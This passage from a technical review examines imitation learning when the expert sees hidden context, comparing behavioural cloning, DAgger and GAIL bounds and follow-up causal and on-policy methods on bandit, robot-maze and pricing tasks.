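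Theorem 5.4 gives a bound for each of three families of methods. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had distinguished these families in *Of Moments and Matching* by what the learner tries to match. The learner doesn't know the true reward function, so it has to match the expert on every function in a set that includes it. The error ε(t) is the largest mismatch on any of these functions at step t. An action's value is the total reward that follows from taking it.

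| What the learner matches | Example | What it needs | Bound on the gap as T grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | GAIL | An environment to practise in | ε_rew(∞) |
| Action values in the states it reaches itself | DAgger | An environment and an expert who answers | H × ε_on(∞) |
| Action values in the expert's states | Cloning | Only the log | Σ_off(∞) |

ε_rew(∞) and ε_on(∞) are the levels that the errors settle to late in the episode. H is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, much like u in the bound for DAgger. Σ_off(∞) is the *sum* of the errors over all steps, including any error from using the history in place of the context.

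The sum appears because, with cloning, one mistake can affect the reward at every remaining step. It can therefore reduce the total reward by an amount proportional to T, which cancels the division by T in the average gap. With GAIL the division remains, so a bad start matters less as episodes get longer. The same holds for DAgger as long as H doesn't grow with T.

Suppose the error is 0.5 for the first ten steps and zero afterwards. Its average over 1,000 steps is 0.005 and keeps falling as the episode gets longer, but its sum stays at 5. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average gap can never exceed 2, so the bound for cloning is uninformative.

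Theorem 5.5 gives an example in which cloning fails, because a weak upper bound alone does not prove that it does. The expert walks along a cliff and receives a reward of 1 per step. One wrong action puts the learner at the bottom, where it receives no reward for the rest of the episode. If the learner is still on the cliff at step t, it falls with probability 1/(t + 1).

This error shrinks towards zero, but the chance of still being on the cliff after step t is

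1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

The learner's average reward is therefore the average of these survival chances. This average also tends to zero, and the average gap tends to 1. By step 1,000 the chance of a wrong action is only 0.1%, but the gap is 0.994.

The proof in the paper's appendix gets a different answer because it omits the chance that the learner has already fallen. Its expression for the gap grows without limit and is about 5.5 for T = 1,000, which is impossible when the penalty at each step is at most 1. The claim that the gap is roughly as large as Σ_off(∞) also fails here, since that sum is infinite. But the conclusion that the gap can persist while the error per step vanishes is correct, because early mistakes can have permanent effects. For example, if a learner falls with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs again, its average gap tends to 0.1.

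The cliff example has no hidden context, but it doesn't show that DAgger would be safe. Not even the expert can climb back up, so H grows with the length of the episode and DAgger's bound becomes weak. *Of Moments and Matching* had already warned that on-policy methods don't fix unrecoverable mistakes. They help most when an early error does little harm, as in the bandit, where a wrong pull wastes one step.

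### Running at a hidden speed

To test the argument on harder tasks, Swamy and colleagues returned to the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots. In each episode the robot had to run at a randomly chosen target speed, which the expert could see. On HalfCheetah, the learner observed only whether it was above or below the target speed. On Ant, it observed nothing about the target for the first 200 steps, then observed the exact speed.

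The team compared cloning with DAgger, testing two versions of each: one that used only the current state and one that used the last five states and four actions. All four started from 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps, and the team repeated each experiment four times. The expert scored 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant.

On both robots, access to history sharply lowered cloning's average reward but not DAgger's. Late in the episode, DAgger with history predicted the expert's actions on its own trajectories better than DAgger without it. When the Ant learners found out the target at step 200, error dropped for every method, especially the two versions of DAgger.

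The most persuasive result is that history made cloning worse, because both versions of cloning had the same demonstrations. The comparison with DAgger is less clean because DAgger had several times as many expert labels, although Swamy and colleagues gave both methods about the same amount of computation. DAgger ran for nine further rounds, each adding 20 new trajectories on HalfCheetah or 25 on Ant, and the expert labelled them all. Giving cloning an equal number of extra demonstrations would have shown how much of DAgger's advantage came from on-policy training. They also didn't test GAIL on these tasks, or any other on-policy method that works without a queryable expert, although the theory covers such methods.

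The tasks test only part of the theory, which concerns histories that keep growing, because these learners remembered only five steps. On Ant, the target speed affected only the reward, which the learner didn't see, so its first 200 steps contained no clue to that speed. That experiment tests whether a policy can recover from an uninformed start, and HalfCheetah is the better test of whether it can use evidence.

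### When the expert never has to look

Later work supports training on the learner's own histories but casts doubt on using DAgger to do it. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, report that DAgger performed worse than cloning when the learner couldn't see everything the expert saw. DAgger labels each step separately. If the goal might be behind any of three doors, the labels for the same history point to different doors, and a learner that reproduces their average wavers between them.

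Their method, ASTEROID, lets the learner explore first, then has the expert perform the task while the hidden facts stay the same. The learner trains on the expert's whole trajectory, with the learner's own earlier attempts as the history. After failing at door A, it sees expert trajectories that lead to B or C, so it learns to pick one of these and go all the way there. After two failures, all the expert's trajectories lead to the last door. Across eleven environments, the method achieved about twice the return of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration.

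But Poddar and colleagues concede that the learner can discover only what the expert's own behaviour would reveal. An expert who knows the code to a safe types it in without reading the note it is written on, so imitation cannot teach the learner to look for the note. Choudhury had met a form of this problem in 2018, when he and other collaborators proved that interactive imitation with histories converges to a known approximation, QMDP, which chooses each action as if all uncertainty will disappear immediately afterwards. Such a policy never takes an action purely to gather information. This does little harm in the bandit, because every pull produces feedback and the added random pulls keep the learner trying all the arms.

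## Can recorded demonstrations be enough?

Swamy and colleagues state that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent latching. Interaction is sufficient only if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes do no lasting harm. The claim that it is necessary is more open to dispute. If it is true, an airline with years of pricing records cannot safely imitate its own experts unless it lets a partly trained policy interact with some environment.

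### What the lower bound proves

The argument that recorded demonstrations can't be enough rests on the cliff example in Theorem 5.5, but Swamy and colleagues chose the learner's errors in that example by hand. The recordings contain the right action for every step, so a clone with enough data and a good enough model would stay on top of the cliff. The theorem shows that a small error on the expert's states guarantees little, but not that every method restricted to recordings must fail. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit example, cloning matches the expert at some combinations of error rates.

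However, it is easy to construct a problem that a learner cannot solve from recordings alone. In an invented example, a bandit has three arms in a ring. The correct arm gives a plus 75% of the time, one neighbour (the lookalike) does the same, and the other neighbour never gives a plus. An expert who never errs pulls only the correct arm, so the recordings are the same whether the lookalike comes before or after it in the ring. A learner trained on them can identify the arm that never gives a plus, but has to guess between the other two. If it practises while the expert names the correct arm, as in DAgger, it soon learns which side the lookalike is on. GAIL wouldn't help, because a learner that settles on the lookalike produces the same pattern of pulls and pluses as an expert.

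So some problems require interaction, and a few require an expert who answers questions. Others require neither, and several groups have tried to identify them.

### Using past actions without trusting them

Wen, Lin and colleagues, who measured copying on simulated robots, also proposed a remedy that uses only the recordings. They trained an adversary to recover the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this while still predicting the next action. This method did better than ordinary cloning with histories on partially observed control tasks.

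Swamy and colleagues object that such methods have no strong guarantees, so success in simulation may not carry over to real problems. They didn't test the methods, so their objection is a reason for caution rather than evidence of failure. The bandit suggests a more specific difficulty, because a learner can't interpret a minus without remembering which arm it pulled. The learner therefore needs its past actions and only has to stop treating them as an expert's choices.

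In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) separate these two uses. In their example, human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when the road is icy. A clone that sees only the road and its own history may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. It should instead judge the ice from how the car responds at that speed.

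A clone infers the context almost correctly when most of the evidence about it comes from the environment's responses. It goes wrong when most of the evidence comes from the expert's choices, as with a consistent expert in a noisy environment, because it then treats its own actions as if the expert had chosen them.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, recordings alone are enough to find the right policy. The hidden variable must stay fixed within an episode, and in every recorded episode the expert must take every action in every state infinitely often. The procedure is then:

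1. For each recorded episode, count how the environment responded to each action in each state. Separately, count how often the expert chose each action.
2. While the learner acts, give more weight to the recorded episodes whose responses match what the learner is seeing. Ignore how often the expert chose the actions.
3. In the current state, act as the experts did in the episodes with the most weight.

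With unlimited data, this gives the policy that uses the on-policy posterior. In the five-arm bandit, the recordings are sufficient because the expert makes mistakes. With a 10% error rate, the expert pulls each wrong arm about 50 times in 2,000 steps, which is enough to show that wrong arms mostly give minuses. In the three-arm ring, the expert never pulls a wrong arm, so the recordings don't show what wrong arms give. For driving, the assumption would require every recorded trip to include every manoeuvre in every situation, including the dangerous ones.

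The practical version of the method drops this assumption and lets the learner explore the environment, which trains a model to infer the hidden variable from the environment's responses. The researchers use this model to fill in the variable in the expert's recordings, then clone the expert with the variable as an extra input. In simulated control problems, Vuorio and colleagues got better results with this method than with ordinary cloning or inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes GAIL. The learner has to interact with the environment but never has to query the expert.

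### When the causal graph is known

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it influences. It defines a task as imitable if the recordings determine a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes in *every* model consistent with the graph.

In their example, a learner without a microphone imitates a human driver who can hear car horns. In a toy version, three variables describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when their sum is odd, and the driver should act exactly when it sounds. A learner with cameras on all sides can work out whether the horn is sounding and match the driver perfectly. A learner without the side camera is right half the time, whatever it does.

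For a single decision, the test starts by deleting the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining association between action and outcome must come from elsewhere, such as a common cause. If the action and outcome are now independent given some set Z of variables that the learner observes before acting, the learner can match the expert's results by copying the expert's action probabilities given Z. If no such Z exists, the task isn't imitable.

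When a task involves several decisions, the test works backwards from the last one, replacing the expert's later decisions in the graph with the learner's. Checking each decision separately against the original graph isn't enough, because the learner's later actions will also differ from the expert's. Each action must either pass the single-decision test in the modified graph or no longer affect the outcome because later actions make up for it. Kumor and colleagues prove that the task is imitable exactly when every action meets one of these two conditions.

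The five-arm bandit fails this test. The context influences both the expert's first pull and the reward, and the learner has seen nothing that reveals it. With the error rates used earlier, the expert's first pull is correct 90% of the time and the learner's 20%. Swamy and colleagues accept such negative results but aim instead to match the expert's average reward over a long episode. A task that fails the test can therefore still be solvable under their goal.

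The method for removing wind avoids the general negative results for another reason. Swamy and colleagues assume that wind is added to the action the pilot intended and that the noise lasts for a limited time. Together, these assumptions make it possible to recover the pilot's intention from past states. A criterion that must hold for every model with the same causal graph can't use the first assumption, because the graph shows only that wind influences the recorded action, not that it is added.

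### Mazes with a misleading compass

Researchers had tried the graphical approach mainly on small, short tasks before *CILBench* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim) introduced a harder benchmark. A simulated four-legged robot has up to 1,000 steps to cross a maze in a hidden wind. The expert gets the robot's heading, while the learner gets a compass reading that mixes the heading with the wind's direction. The causal learners follow the causal graph and leave out the compass, while the naive ones use every input. On the medium maze, the expert succeeded in 89% of episodes, causal cloning in 67%, causal GAIL in 47%, and naive cloning and naive GAIL in none.

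Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, added a humanoid robot disturbed by hidden tremors. Applying the criterion to a graph with thousands of steps is impractical, so they applied it to a short stretch and reused the result throughout the episode. They also adapted two algorithms that let the learner practise. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own, then trains by reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn learns action values consistent with the expert's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method reached the goal.

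| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Naive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

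With the right inputs, cloning from recordings works fairly well on the medium maze. But its success rate relative to the expert falls from 89% to 71% and then 31% over the first three tasks, as small errors lead the robot into places the expert never visited. (On the last task, even the expert succeeds too rarely for a useful comparison.) Causal SQIL and causal IQ-Learn hold up better. Tagor and colleagues call them off-policy in the usual reinforcement learning sense, because they reuse stored data, but in imitation learning terms they are on-policy, because they also train on trajectories the learner produces.

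This supports Swamy and colleagues on the value of practice, but even with practice, causal GAIL learned to navigate only about the first two-thirds of the route through the large maze. The researchers attribute this to the learner completing the maze too rarely to get a useful signal about the later parts.

The benchmark provides little evidence about latching. During training, while the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the naive versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned about as much reward as the causal versions. Their performance collapsed only when the researchers changed the wind's distribution, which suggests that they had relied on the compass, whose readings no longer meant the same thing. The causal methods avoided this because the researchers supplied the causal graph. On a real robot, someone would have to know in advance that the compass was misleading.

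### Both hidden variables at once

The most ambitious attempt to avoid interaction altogether is *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, by Daqian Shao, Thomas Kleine Buening and Marta Kwiatkowska. In their airline example, experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the records leave out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, are then added to the price. The recorded action is

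aₜ = π_E(sₜ, oₜ) + nₜ

where oₜ is what only the expert sees, and nₜ is noise that is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The learner can't observe oₜ, so its target is the expert's average intended action given the history, π(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, oₜ) | hₜ]. Cloning with history learns this target plus the expected noise. To remove the noise, Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps ago as an instrument:

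E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

This is the condition ResiduIL uses, but with whole histories instead of single states. The DML-IL algorithm first fits a model that generates the next k steps from an older history, then trains the policy on the generated histories.

As with DoubIL, the pseudocode doesn't quite match the theory. It generates a history and an action together and minimises the ordinary error between the action and the policy's output. With a perfect model and squared error, this would reproduce cloning, because the generated pairs would be correlated in the same way as the recorded ones. The stated objective instead averages over generated histories before measuring the error. The code probably does the same, since the results differ so much from cloning's.

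Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a ticket-pricing task and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed. Each learner had 40 recorded trajectories of 500 steps, with noise lasting from 1 to 20 steps. DML-IL earned the most reward of the learned policies on all four tasks. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer what the expert knew. Cloning failed with or without history, and on ticket pricing it did little better than a random policy.

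DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. With 20-step noise on the pricing task, it did about as well as ResiduIL, because a history that old contains little information about current demand. The user also has to supply k. When the noise lasted 10 steps, setting k to 6 lowered the simulated HalfCheetah robot's score only from 0.72 to 0.69, where 1 is the expert's score without noise, but setting it to 5 lowered the score to 0.35. Ticket pricing was more sensitive, and its score fell from 0.62 to 0.39 at k = 6.

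These results don't refute the second 2022 paper. Shao and colleagues cite it as the source of cloning with history, but Swamy and colleagues used that method as a baseline and warned against it. Their remedy was on-policy training with histories, and Shao and colleagues didn't include DAgger or GAIL in their comparison.

DML-IL's target doesn't prevent latching either. It averages over what the expert might have known, given a history that the *expert* produced, so past actions still count as evidence of the expert's knowledge. The instrument removes the noise but not this self-delusion. Without noise, the target is exactly what cloning with history learns. In the five-arm bandit, it would still give a 50% probability to an arm that has just failed.

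Shao and colleagues bound the loss in total reward by T²(cκε + 2δ), where c, κ and ε mean the same as in the bound for correlated noise. The new term δ measures how much uncertainty an expert's history leaves about oₜ. With T = 500 and δ = 0.01, the δ term alone contributes 5,000, which exceeds the largest possible difference in total reward, 1,000, if each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. The bound extends the 2022 result for cloning, not the two for on-policy methods.

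The robot experiments probably avoided latching because the hidden speed was easy to infer. Shao and colleagues rescaled the simulated robots' recorded positions by the target speed so that past movement would reveal it. Vuorio and colleagues point out that cloning with history infers the context almost correctly when most of the evidence comes from the environment's responses. The experiments therefore show that recordings can be enough when the noise is additive and short-lived and the robot's movement reveals the context. A fairer test of latching would hide a fact that shows up mainly in the expert's choices.

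### When a teacher or practice pays

If a simulator is available, engineers can train their own expert and query it as often as they like. They give the expert access to the full state, then train a student to imitate it using only the observations the real robot will have. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach, called distillation, with reinforcement learning directly from the student's limited observations. Bagnell, who co-wrote both 2022 papers, is also a co-author of this one. It lists Choudhury's 2025 work on language models among distillation's successes.

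The team used three simulated walking tasks in which the student saw the last three observations. Distillation with DAgger became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added more noise to the motors. In their theoretical model, distillation is competitive when the environment is deterministic, but randomness can leave an error that more training cannot remove.

They measure the difficulty by the probability that the student would be wrong if it guessed the most likely state. The reward an ideal student loses relative to the teacher is at most twice the sum of this probability over all steps. If the student would be wrong 0.1% of the time at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where the largest possible total is 1. In a deterministic world, new observations keep narrowing down the same unknown, whereas random motion keeps adding new unknowns. The fixed contexts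 of the 2022 paper are a favourable case because a fact that never changes gets easier to infer as evidence accumulates.

Song and colleagues also found that the teacher that performs the task best isn't always the best one to imitate. Training the teacher with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better student. A likely reason is that such a teacher acts similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses those states.

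Interaction can also help when nothing is hidden but the learner's model is too simple to reproduce the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that with interaction, the learner only needs to represent the *value* of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, if a driver chooses unpredictably between two equally fast routes, the choice is hard to model, but the values are simple because they are equal.

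Their algorithm, OVI, lets the learner act and queries the expert about the states the learner reaches. It learns the policy for one time step before moving on to the next, and it builds on *Of Moments and Matching*. The team proves that, in general, no method can achieve this from recordings alone. A learner that matches only the expert's reward may take the other route, where the recordings have no data. In experiments with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI beat cloning, DAgger and a value-based method restricted to recordings. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

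Viano and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive imitation disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. This agrees with the easy regime of Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues. A hidden context prevents accurate representation because the learner lacks one of the policy's inputs. OVI's guarantee doesn't directly cover hidden contexts either, because the value of an action also depends on the context.
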